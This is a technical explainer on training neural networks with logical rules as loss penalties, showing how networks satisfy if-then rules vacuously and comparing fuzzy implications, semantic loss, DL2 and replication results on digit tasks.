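# How neural networks satisfy logical constraints for the wrong reasons

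## How is a logical rule turned into a training penalty?

Learning with logical constraints is a machine learning technique in which engineers train a neural network on rules as well as examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels people have given to a set of examples, such as "dog" or "truck" for photographs. A rule instead relates outputs to one another for every example, as in "if there is a pedestrian in the road, the car must stop". To teach a network a rule, engineers usually convert it into a penalty, a number that is zero when the outputs obey the rule and grows as they break it. Training then reduces the penalty together with the ordinary error. The technique belongs to neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with explicit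 logic. A known weakness is that a network's outputs can satisfy a rule for reasons the rule's author did not intend.

### The rule and its truth table

Most background knowledge takes the form "if P then Q", as Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, point out. P is the antecedent and Q the consequent. In standard logic the truth of the whole depends on nothing but the truth of these two parts:

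| P: there is a pedestrian | Q: the car stops | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Only one row breaks the rule, the one with a pedestrian and a car that drives on. In the last two rows the road is empty, and the rule is true whatever the car does, because a driver on an empty road has not broken a rule about pedestrians and logic allows only true or false. The table also requires no connection between P and Q, so it does not matter whether the car stops because of the pedestrian.

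"If P then Q" is therefore equivalent to "not P, or Q", which is true in the same three rows. This form is useful because we can write the rule in arithmetic once we have arithmetic versions of "not" and "or".

### From truth values to a loss

A classifier does not output "true" or "false". It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class, which people commonly read as a probability. Fuzzy logic, a branch of logic that admits degrees of truth, offers a way to calculate with such numbers directly: 0 is completely false, 1 is completely true, and everything in between is a truth value too. Let *a* be the network's output for "there is a pedestrian" and *c* its output for "the car stops". In the product version of fuzzy logic, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Applied to "not P, or Q", this gives

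(1 − a) + c − (1 − a)c = 1 − a + ac.

The penalty is the amount by which this truth value falls short of 1:

penalty = a(1 − c).

When *a* and *c* are each 0 or 1, the penalty agrees with the rule's truth table. It is 1 when there is a pedestrian and no stop, where the rule is broken, and 0 in the other three cases. Between these values it varies smoothly. If the network assigns 0.8 to the pedestrian and 0.1 to stopping, the penalty is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72, and the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

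Engineers add the penalty to whatever error measure the network already has:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where the task loss measures disagreement with the labels and the weight λ sets how much the rule counts. Training then proceeds by gradient descent. For each parameter θ, the training program calculates how fast the total loss would change if θ increased slightly, and moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the new θ is θ − ε × (∂ total loss / ∂θ), with a small step size ε. A bare verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would be useless here. It stays constant under almost every small change of the parameters, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere and gives the program no direction to follow.

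van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, work through a case that shows what the method is good for. An image contains two objects. The network assigns 0.9 to the first being a chair and 0.95 to the second being part of the first, but only 0.5 to the second being a cushion and 0.1 to its being an armrest. Nobody has labelled the image. There is only a rule, that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. With the product operators the rule has a truth value of 0.612, and of all the network's outputs the one with the largest influence on that value is "the second object is a cushion", with a derivative of about 0.77. A gradient step on these outputs therefore raises that one most, which is the correction that a human supervisor who knew the rule would probably suggest. In this case the rule takes the place of a label.

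### Two other translations of the same rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from probability instead of degrees of truth. Imagine drawing "true" or "false" at random for each output, independently, with the probabilities that the network assigns. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the result satisfies the rule. For the pedestrian rule one adds up the three satisfying rows of the truth table:

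ac + (1 − a)c + (1 − a)(1 − c) = 1 − a(1 − c),

so that

semantic loss = −log(1 − a(1 − c)).

With a = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the three rows contribute 0.08, 0.02 and 0.18, which sum to 0.28. The loss is about 1.27 with the natural logarithm.

For this rule, the semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the product truth value, so both penalties rank any two predictions in the same order. They differ in steepness, since the fuzzy penalty can never exceed 1, whereas the semantic loss grows without limit as the violation becomes certain. The two penalties diverge further on more complicated formulas. "P and P" means the same as "P", but if "P" has a truth value of 0.8, the product operators give "P and P" a value of 0.64. Xu and colleagues prove that the semantic loss is always the same for logically equivalent formulas. However, it is harder to compute, because the number of possible true-false assignments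 doubles with each additional variable. Summing over them directly is infeasible for large rules, so users first have to compile the rule into a more compact form.

DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic), a system by Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), builds its penalties from comparisons between quantities. The penalty for "t ≤ t′" is max(t − t′, 0), the amount by which t exceeds t′. The penalty for "A and B" is the sum of the two penalties, and the penalty for "A or B" is their product. Since no penalty is negative, a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero if either part is, so the loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds. DL2 translates "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q".

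To state the pedestrian rule in DL2 one has to decide which comparisons stand for "true". With a threshold of one half, the rule becomes "a ≤ 0.5, or c ≥ 0.5", and its loss is

max(a − 0.5, 0) × max(0.5 − c, 0),

which is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the same prediction as before. If one puts the thresholds at the extremes, "a ≤ 0, or c ≥ 1", the loss is a(1 − c), and the product penalty has returned by another route. The advantage of DL2 lies elsewhere, in the range of things it can express. Its comparisons may involve inputs, internal neurons and any numerical output, and not only probabilities of classes.

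### The weight

The three penalties for the same prediction, 0.72, 1.27 and 0.12, are on different scales, so the weight λ has to correct for scale as well as reflect how important the rule is. The idea of weighting rules is older than these systems. Pinkas and Cohen (2017), in *Artificial Neural Networks that Learn to Satisfy Logic Constraints*, trained networks to plan how to stack blocks. They gave a weight of 1000 to rules that a valid plan must obey and 1 to preferences, such as avoiding unnecessary moves.

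There is no such obvious choice of weight for rules that compete with a task loss. Flinkow and colleagues tried fifteen weights between 0 and 10 for each combination of dataset, rule and translation. One dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small photographs in ten classes, and its rules expressed similarities, for instance that if "car" is a plausible answer then "truck" should score at least as high as "dog". Without any penalty, the network satisfied these rules 48.65% of the time. The product translation, with a weight of 0.8, raised this to 80.51% and left classification accuracy practically unchanged at about 79%. DL2, with a weight of 0.4, reached only 52.21%, and Flinkow and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a poorly chosen weight. They found that results rose and fell irregularly as the weight changed, and that a bad choice of weight could make a supposedly inferior translation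 look better than a superior one. A single experiment that appears to show one logic beating another may therefore reflect the choice of weights. The percentages also count a rule as satisfied when its antecedent is false.

### Concepts without labels

So far we have assumed that the network has an output for "pedestrian". A driving dataset may record what the camera saw and whether the car should have stopped, but not which images contain pedestrians. To train the output directly, somebody would have to label the pedestrians in each image, and then do the same for red lights, green lights and every other property that the rules mention.

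*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a commonly used architecture with two parts. The concept extractor is a neural network that predicts concepts, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", from the raw input. The inference layer is fixed and uses the rules to derive the final label from those concepts. For example, the rule might be to stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the extractor assigns independent probabilities of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, the inference layer gives stopping a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the correct action was to drive on, the error passes back through the rule's arithmetic and changes the extractor. This training needs labels only for the action. Concept labels are expensive, and most applications have none.

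DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced, is probably the best-known system of this type. It is a programming language for probabilistic logic in which a neural network can supply the probabilities of basic facts. In the standard demonstration, the input is a pair of images of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The program contains the definition of addition, and the network has to learn to read digits. To find the probability that the sum is 8, the program adds up the probabilities of the nine pairs of digits that make 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. Although the individual images were never labelled, the system predicted sums better than a conventional network that classified each pair of images directly as one of the 19 possible sums. It could also add numbers of several digits without further training.

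Logic Tensor Networks apply fuzzy logic to the same problem. In the framework described by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), an object is an array of numbers, and a concept is a function, typically a neural network, that returns a truth value. Training searches for the parameters that make the rules, taken together, as true as possible. "For every image" becomes a kind of average over images. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three cases, in which the antecedent has the truth values 0, 1 and 1 and the consequent has 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The product implication gives the cases truth values of 1, 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.83. Without the first case, to which the rule does not apply, the mean is 0.75. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the framework to business processes such as the handling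 of loan applications.

Badreddine and colleagues use "grounding" to mean the assignment of numbers and functions to symbols. More generally, the grounding of a concept is the link between its name and whatever in the input makes the network predict it. The engineer who writes "pedestrian" in a rule knows what the word means, but in the concept extractor it is just one output among others. Unless there are labels for that output, only the rules and the final labels connect it with actual pedestrians.

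### Why engineers train with rules

One motive is to reduce the number of labels needed. Xu and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits with only 100 of the images labelled, and added a semantic loss for the rule that exactly one of the ten classes is correct. Accuracy was 98.38%, against 78.46% for a similar network that learned from the labelled images alone. With all the images labelled, the difference disappeared (99.36% against 99.34%). A simpler term that merely favours confident predictions reached 96.27% with the same 100 labels, so the logical form of the rule accounted for only about two percentage points of the improvement. However, this rule is about the simplest one could choose, and Xu and colleagues know of no straightforward way to extend the simpler term to complex rules.

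The other motive is compliance. Some knowledge is hard to convey through labelled examples, and in applications like driving, a prediction that violates a safety rule may be worse than an ordinary mistake. Rules can also make the remaining mistakes milder. Fischer and colleagues required an image classifier to give the group of all human classes together a probability close to 0 or close to 1, so it would more often mistake a boy for a man than for a bicycle. However, as Flinkow and colleagues note, training with a logical loss does not prove that the rule will hold for every input. Such a proof requires formal verification.

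But even a network that satisfies the rule on every input may not have learned what the rule was for. It may have made the antecedent false where it should be true, which satisfies the rule vacuously. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this "shortcut satisfaction" in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. The network may also have attached the wrong meaning to a concept and still produce correct labels that obey all the rules, which Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut. Or its parameters may have followed gradients that come from the arithmetic used for "and", "or" and "if-then" rather than from what whoever wrote the rule intended.

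## How do networks satisfy an if-then rule by making the "if" part false?

A network can satisfy an if-then rule by making the "if" part false where it should be true, but it then learns nothing from the rule about the "then" part. The clearest demonstration of this vacuous satisfaction is an experiment in which a network had to learn the digit 6 from a single rule.

### A digit without labels

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues removed the labels from all the sixes in its training set and kept the other labels. To replace the missing labels, they added the rule that if an image turned by 180 degrees is a nine, then the original image is a six. The network learns what a nine looks like from the labelled examples, so it should classify an upside-down six as a nine. This makes the "if" part true, and the rule then requires the network to classify the upright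 image as a six.

They trained a small image classifier for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the results over five runs. For comparison, they trained one network without the rule and others with existing methods, including two versions of PD, a method by Nandwani and colleagues. The first column of figures gives accuracy on all ten digits, and the other three cover only the sixes in the test set.

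| Method | Accuracy, all digits (%) | Rule satisfied (%) | Upside-down six not classified as nine (%) | Six classified as six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| PD, first version | 89.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| PD, second version | 89.3 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
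| Dual variables (the remedy) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

The network trained with the semantic loss satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the sixes, and the one trained with DL2 on 91.3%, yet neither recognised a single six. In every row but the last, the rule held exactly as often as its "if" part was false, so those networks satisfied it only by making the "if" part false.

In the first row, the network trained without the rule classified 72.6% of the upside-down sixes as nines, so the "if" part was already true for most sixes. After training on the rule, that figure was 8.7% with DL2 and 3.0% with the semantic loss. The training had mostly undone something the network had got right. Sixes make up nearly a tenth of the test images, so a network that recognises none of them can reach an accuracy of only about 90%. The DL2 network reached 89.3%, so it must still have classified nearly all the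 real nines correctly. It had therefore learned to tell an upside-down six from a nine, although the rule was based on their looking alike.

The training data favoured this solution. There were no labelled sixes, so missing a six did not raise the task loss. Every labelled image showed some other digit, so training on it pushed the network's score for "six" down. The penalty may add to the problem, since its gradient often acts more strongly on the antecedent than on the consequent.

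### Weighting the two halves of the rule

Li and colleagues argue that the usual penalties measure whether a rule holds and take no account of how. Their remedy has two parts. The first starts from "not P, or Q" and gives each half a cost, the amount by which it falls short of being true. Suppose the network gives "nine" a probability of 0.7 for the upside-down image and "six" a probability of 0.05 for the upright one. If only 0 and 1 count as fully false and fully true, "not a nine" costs 0.7 and "a six" costs 0.95. DL2 would multiply the two costs, whereas Li and colleagues take a weighted average:

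cost of the rule = τ₁ × cost(not P) + τ₂ × cost(Q),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are not negative and add up to 1. They call these weights dual variables, a term from the theory of optimisation. Training goes as follows:

1. Both weights start at 0.5, so the rule costs 0.825 in the example. Reducing either half's cost by a given amount lowers the total equally, and the gradient therefore acts on both halves with the same strength. With DL2's product it would act on the antecedent with a strength of 0.95 and on the consequent with only 0.7.
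2. The training program takes a gradient step on the network's parameters.
3. It then takes a gradient step on the weights. Since the aim is to lower the average, weight moves to whichever half is cheaper at that moment.
4. The program repeats these steps. If the weights converge, all the weight ends up on the cheaper half.

When a formula joins several such clauses with "and", the program uses a second set of weights, which it shifts the opposite way, towards the clause with the highest loss.

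Step 3 can go wrong. In the example, "not a nine" is the easier half to satisfy, so the weights at first move towards the vacuous solution. The remedy can succeed only if "a six" becomes the easier half before the weights have moved too far. This is plausible, because training on the labelled nines keeps pushing the network back towards classifying upside-down sixes as nines, which keeps "not a nine" hard to satisfy. Li and colleagues plot the weights during training and find that for sixes they do converge to the intended half, but they do not prove that this has to happen.

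The second part of the remedy replaces the hand-picked weight λ between the rule and the task loss. Li and colleagues treat the cost of the rule as a random quantity whose target value is zero, and penalise the difference between its distribution and that target. They call this a variational framework. Leaving out a correction term and a constant, the rule's contribution for each example comes to

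log δ + cost² / (2δ²),

where δ measures how far the costs typically lie from zero. After each step on the parameters, the program sets δ² to the average cost over the current batch of examples, but never below 0.01. The squared cost therefore has a weight of 1/(2δ²). This weight is 1 when the average cost is 0.5, and rises to 50 when the average has fallen to 0.01. As the network comes closer to satisfying the rule, the remaining violations count for more, and nobody has to choose λ.

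With both changes, accuracy over all digits rose to 98.8%, which Li and colleagues describe as comparable to training with every label, and the network recognised 97.7% of the sixes. From the three rates in the last row of the table, we can also work out how the sixes were distributed over the rule's truth table. For 49.2% of them, antecedent and consequent were both true, which is the case the rule was written for. Another 48.5% were correctly classified as sixes, but their upside-down versions were not classified as nines. The remaining 2.3% were errors, about half of which broke the rule. So even with both changes, the antecedent was false for about half of the sixes, more often than in the network trained without the rule. Li and colleagues report results on this task only for the dual variables and the variational loss together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

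### The vacuous solution still has zero loss

It would be natural to assume that the remedy makes the vacuous solution unattractive. However, the first theorem of Li and colleagues implies that it does not. According to the theorem, once the weights have converged, the cost of a formula made of clauses joined by "and" is the highest cost of any clause, and the cost of each clause is the lowest cost of any of its parts. The digit rule is a single clause with two parts, so

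cost of the rule = min(cost(not P), cost(Q)).

If the network never classifies an upside-down six as a nine, cost(not P) is zero. The minimum is then also zero, whatever the network does with upright sixes, so this vacuous solution scores the same as the intended one.

The same theorem states that the penalty is zero if and only if the formula holds, as it should be in a translation of logic. The truth table counts a rule with a false "if" part as true, so any penalty that is faithful to the table in this sense must be zero for the vacuous solution. Strengthening the rule to "the upside-down image is a nine if and only if the image is a six" would not help, because that statement is also true when both halves are false.

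The paper's other theorems do not exclude the vacuous solution. One guarantees that if a formula entails another, it never has a lower loss than the other. But "the upside-down image is not a nine" and "the image is a six" each entail the rule, so the theorem applies equally to both. Another guarantees that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. A network that fits all the labelled digits and satisfies the rule vacuously is already at such a point.

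The remedy must therefore work by changing the path that training takes. It gives the "then" part of the rule a better chance at the start, and if the network learns sixes quickly enough, it reaches the good solution before the bad one. This success may depend on the starting point, the length of training and the step size, and rerunning the training with different settings would test this.

### The rerun

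Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the experiment, which they call MNIST-6, with eight systems, including a plain network without the rule. They also ran a reversed version, MNIST-9, in which the nines have no labels and the rule is "if the upside-down image is a six, the image is a nine". Each training example combined an image of the unlabelled digit, an upside-down copy of that image, and a labelled image of another digit. This made the task easier than in most applications, where nobody would know which of the unlabelled images the rule was meant for.

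The figures are averages over ten runs. "Antecedent false" is the share of test images of the missing digit that the network did not classify as the other digit when they were shown upside down.

| System | MNIST-6: accuracy (%) | Antecedent false (%) | Sixes recognised (%) | MNIST-9: accuracy (%) | Antecedent false (%) | Nines recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
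| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 87.3 | 31.2 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 | 59.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 87.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Dual variables | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 65.6 |

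The failure replicated well. The semantic loss and DeepProbLog again recognised no sixes, and Logic Tensor Networks recognised 7.8% of them, less than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

The remedy did not replicate. With the dual variables, the network recognised 97.7% of the sixes in the original experiment but 0.0% in Takemura and Inoue's, where accuracy over all digits was also lower than with no rule. Takemura and Inoue based their version on Li and colleagues' published code and do not explain the discrepancy, but the training settings differed considerably. Takemura and Inoue trained for five epochs on 10,000 examples, mostly in batches of 32, or roughly 1,600 gradient steps. Li and colleagues trained for 60 epochs in batches of 128, which is about 28,000 steps if they used all 60,000 MNIST training images. Five epochs may have been too few for the network to learn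 sixes, or the weights may have settled on the wrong half early and stayed there. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right. It seems safe to conclude that the remedy can work but is not robust to changes in the training settings.

### Why did two systems succeed?

One of the two successful systems is the matrix method, which Takemura and Inoue propose themselves. It states the rule as a prohibition: the upside-down image must not be a nine while the upright image is something other than a six. An auxiliary statement, z, becomes true to the degree that the forbidden combination occurs, and training penalises any z above zero. Matrices of zeros and ones record which statements appear in which rule, so that the program can evaluate all the rules with a few matrix operations. Let *a* be the network's output for "the upside-down image is a nine" and *c* its output for "the image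 is a six". For this rule the operations reduce to

z = max(0, a − c),

and the loss is −log(1 − z). With a = 0.7 and c = 0.05, z is 0.65 and the loss is about 1.05.

Takemura and Inoue attribute their result to one-to-one grounding, in which each output of the network corresponds directly to one statement in the logic. In their account, a network trained with the semantic loss can satisfy the rule by spreading probability over all the digits other than nine, without settling on any of them. An atom is an elementary statement such as "the image is a six". Their own encoding, they write, requires "each atom to take a near-binary value", so the network can satisfy the rule only by actually classifying the digit.

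This explanation does not fit their formula. The loss is zero whenever *c* is at least as large as *a*. A network that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 for both images would have *a* = *c* = 0.1 and no loss, though its outputs would not be near-binary. Requiring values close to 0 or 1 also cannot rule out the vacuous solution, which sets both *a* and *c* to 0 and has zero loss.

NeurASP poses another difficulty. It connects a neural network to answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for the sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. Takemura and Inoue classify NeurASP as having explicit grounding too, and its program contains the same prohibition, yet it recognised 0.0% of the missing digits in both experiments. They acknowledge this and suggest that a system also needs to evaluate the rules continuously instead of having a solver enumerate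 discrete solutions. That may be right, but they credit only the matrix method with both features, so only one case in the comparison supports the revised explanation.

The MNIST-9 results add to the doubt. Without a rule, the plain network classified 81.9% of the upside-down nines as sixes, against 67.0% of the upside-down sixes as nines, so the antecedent was more often correct to begin with. Yet the matrix method's recognition of the missing digit fell from 92.3% in the earlier experiment to 65.6%, when one would expect it to do at least as well. Grounding was the same in both experiments, so it cannot explain the difference.

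The arithmetic may be a simpler explanation. In max(0, a − c), the antecedent a and the consequent c have equal and opposite influence, so the gradient raises c as strongly as it lowers a. Takemura and Inoue could have tested this by substituting other versions of "and", but they compared them only on digit addition. Equal influence cannot be the whole explanation, because the dual variables also start with equal weights and failed in the same rerun.

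The other successful system is DeepStochLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic grammars. It recognised 97.7% of the sixes and 96.2% of the nines, more than the matrix method in both cases, which Takemura and Inoue credit to "probabilistic exploration". However, the part of its program that they print is a grammar in which an upside-down nine counts as a 6 and every other upside-down digit counts as itself, whereas DeepProbLog received a translation of "not a nine, or a six". DeepStochLog may therefore have succeeded because the knowledge was stated differently, not because it handles the same rule better.

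Both systems were also much less accurate when Takemura and Inoue tested them on USPS, a collection of digits from the US postal service. The matrix method recognised 42.4% of the sixes and DeepStochLog 56.6%. For nines, the figures were 19.4% and 10.7%.

### Measuring each half separately

Neither experiment would have revealed much if it had recorded only how often the rule held. On USPS, Li and colleagues found that the semantic loss, DL2 and their own remedy all satisfied the rule on exactly 98.8% of the sixes. The share of sixes that the networks recognised was 0.0% for the first two and 75.2% for the remedy. The measurement that separates them is per-literal satisfaction, the rate at which each part of the rule holds by itself. (In logic, a literal is an elementary statement or its negation, here "the upside-down image is not a nine" and "the image is a six".)

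To measure this, an engineer needs test examples for which the antecedent should be true. On a picture of a three, the antecedent of the digit rule should be false, so a network that makes it false is correct. The engineer therefore needs a few labels for the concept that had no labels in training, though far fewer than training would require. The engineer then counts how often the network makes the antecedent false on these examples and how often it makes the consequent true.

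Both counts are necessary, and so is accuracy on the other classes. A high rate for the consequent is meaningless if the network makes it true everywhere, which is another trivial way to satisfy an if-then rule. Takemura and Inoue trained one linear baseline that classified 17.8% of the sixes correctly, more than Logic Tensor Networks did, but its overall accuracy was 11.9%, barely better than chance.

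A high rate of false antecedents is also ambiguous, because a network can make the antecedent false and still learn the consequent. By the end of training on MNIST-9, DeepStochLog made the antecedent false for 99.0% of the nines but still recognised 96.2% of them, so at least 95.2% of the nines had both a false antecedent and a true consequent.

Rules without an "if" can have the same problem. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten formulas under the rule that two arithmetic operators never stand side by side, so each pair of neighbouring symbols must be two digits or one digit and one operator. A network that classified every symbol as a digit would always satisfy this rule. With labels for 2% of the training data, their method satisfied the rule 82.4% of the time and DL2 57.5%, but they don't break these figures down by the two allowed combinations.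 Their method also calculated the formulas' values somewhat more accurately than DL2 (65.1% against 62.9%), so it cannot have relied only on classifying every symbol as a digit.

### An older check from hardware verification

Engineers who verify hardware met the same problem long before anyone trained networks with rules. A model checker is a program that examines every possible behaviour of a system, such as a chip design, to determine whether the system satisfies a specification. The specification is a formula in temporal logic, which can express what happens "always" or "eventually". If the formula fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, a behaviour that breaks it. If the formula holds, most model checkers traditionally reported only success, but *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* points out that a property "may hold for the wrong reason".

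The usual example is the requirement that every request eventually receives an acknowledgment. Suppose a designer connects the request line wrongly, so that no request ever occurs. The requirement still holds, because no request goes unanswered, and the engineer has no reason to look for the fault.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that controls AI agents, credits Beer and colleagues with identifying this failure in 2001 and giving an efficient way to detect it. Kupferman and Vardi then formalised the idea in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines a formula as vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula never changes the result. Trying every replacement would be impossible, but in the example one is enough. The engineer replaces "an acknowledgment eventually follows" with "false"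 and runs the model checker again. The formula now requires every request to lead to something impossible, so it can hold only if there are no requests. If it still passes, the original success was vacuous. In a system that works properly, the altered formula fails, and the counterexample is a behaviour in which a request occurs and the engineer can see the acknowledgment arrive.

The same replacement works on the digit rule. If we replace "the image is a six" with "false", the rule becomes "the upside-down image is not a nine", and the results of Li and colleagues already show how often this holds. With the semantic loss, the original and altered rules each held on 97.0% of the MNIST sixes. With DL2, each held on 91.3%. With the dual variables, the rate fell from 98.9% for the original rule to 49.7% for the altered one, so on about half of the sixes the rule held only because the network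 recognised the digit. Measuring how often the antecedent is false is therefore effectively a vacuity check, but it covers only the images in the test set, whereas a model checker covers every behaviour of the system it is given.

Vacuity checking has become a standard step in commercial model checkers, as *Bounded Loops* reports, but nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written tests that decide whether an AI agent's work passes. The check also raises false alarms. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that engineers do not regard every vacuity they find in real designs as a problem, and it concentrates on the case in which an antecedent fails. DeepStochLog on MNIST-9 would be a false alarm. Replacing the consequent with "false" could lower the rule's satisfaction by at most one percentage point, which looks like vacuous satisfaction, and only the separate count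 for the consequent shows that the network recognises nines.

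## Which half of an if-then rule does the gradient change?

A penalty for breaking "if P then Q" falls when the network lowers its output for P or raises its output for Q. Gradient descent usually does some of both, in a proportion that depends on the formula the engineer uses for "if-then". Logicians have proposed many such formulas, which they call fuzzy implications. All of them agree with the truth table when P and Q are exactly 0 or 1, but their derivatives differ a great deal.

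### Five versions of "if-then"

Let *a* again be the truth value of the antecedent and *c* that of the consequent. van Krieken and colleagues calculated, for a wide range of implications, how fast the rule's truth value rises as *c* goes up and as *a* goes down. These are the five most common ones:

| Implication | Truth value of the rule | Upward pull on c | Downward pull on a |
|---|---|---|---|
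| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | a | 1 − c |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 1 if a + c > 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if a + c < 1, otherwise 0 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 1/a if a > c, otherwise 0 | c/a² if a > c, otherwise 0 |

The Reichenbach implication is the product translation, whose penalty is a(1 − c). Gradient descent on this penalty raises the consequent in proportion to how true the antecedent is, and lowers the antecedent in proportion to how false the consequent is. The first correction mirrors modus ponens (P is true, so Q must be true), and the second mirrors modus tollens (Q is false, so P must be false).

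The Łukasiewicz and Kleene-Dienes implications both treat "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q", but they use different versions of "or". Under Łukasiewicz, the gradient lowers P and raises Q by the same amount until their truth values are equal. Under Kleene-Dienes, it changes only one half of the rule, whichever of "not P" and "Q" is already closer to being true.

The Gödel and Goguen implications are derived differently. They give the rule the largest truth value that, when combined with P by "and", yields no more than the truth value of Q. The Gödel implication leaves the antecedent unchanged and raises the consequent until it matches the antecedent. Goguen changes both halves, the consequent more strongly, but its gradient on the consequent grows as the antecedent becomes less likely, when it should shrink. If a network gives "raven" 0.1 and "black" 0, the gradient on "black" is 10, compared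 with only 1 if the network is certain that the object is a raven.

### Following the penalty to zero

A derivative describes one small step. To find out where training ends, we have to follow the steps, and for the product penalty this is easy if we treat *a* and *c* as free variables that gradient descent can move directly. Write u for 1 − c, the distance of the consequent from full truth, so that the penalty is au. With very small steps, *a* falls at speed u and u falls at speed *a*. The square of *a* therefore changes at the rate −2au, and so does the square of u. Their difference,

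a² − (1 − c)²,

stays constant throughout training.

The penalty reaches zero when either *a* or 1 − *c* does, and whichever starts smaller gets there first. If *a* + *c* is below 1, training ends with the antecedent at 0 and the consequent at 1 − √((1 − *c*)² − *a*²), where *a* and *c* are the starting values. If *a* + *c* is above 1, the consequent ends at 1 and the antecedent at √(*a*² − (1 − *c*)²). In *Semi-Supervised Learning using Differentiable Reasoning*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2019) had already noted that the consequent receives the larger gradient whenever *a* exceeds 1 − *c*. Because of the conserved quantity, training cannot cross the line *a* = 1 − *c*, so the starting values alone determine whether the antecedent falls to 0 or the consequent rises to 1.

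In an example from the later study of fuzzy operators, a network gives "raven" 0.6 and "black" 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues write that gradient descent could end near 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black", and the formula agrees, giving √(0.36 − 0.25) = 0.33 and 1. "Black" rises to 1, as intended, because 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 1, but the network also loses nearly half of its confidence that the object is a raven. The same threshold explains why the chair example worked so well, since the truth values of its antecedent (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855) and consequent (0.55) add up to 1.4.

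The driving example lies on the other side. The network gives "there is a pedestrian" 0.8 and "the car stops" 0.1, and the sum is 0.9. This is where each implication takes the prediction, with outputs above one half read as "yes":

| Implication | Pedestrian (a) at the end | Car stops (c) at the end | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 0 | 0.59 | no pedestrian, car stops |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.45 | 0.45 | no pedestrian, car drives on |
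| Kleene-Dienes | 0 | 0.1 | no pedestrian, car drives on |
| Gödel | 0.8 | 0.8 | pedestrian, car stops |
| Goguen | 0.57 | 0.57 | pedestrian, car stops |

For Goguen, a² + c² stays constant, so the prediction moves along a circle until a and c are equal. The rule ends up fully true in all five rows, but only the last two still predict a pedestrian. The network's score for a pedestrian in the road starts fairly high, then falls to a very low value under Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes and to slightly below one half under Łukasiewicz.

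The semantic loss gives the same result as Reichenbach. It is −log(1 − a(1 − c)), so its gradient is that of the product penalty divided by 1 − a(1 − c). Both halves of the rule have the same divisor, so the ratio between their pulls doesn't change. At the start of the driving example the divisor is 0.28, which makes both pulls about 3.6 times as strong. The prediction follows the same curve to the same end, at a different speed. This holds for any increasing function of the penalty, so taking a logarithm, squaring or rescaling cannot change which half of the rule a single example loses.

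### From outputs to scores

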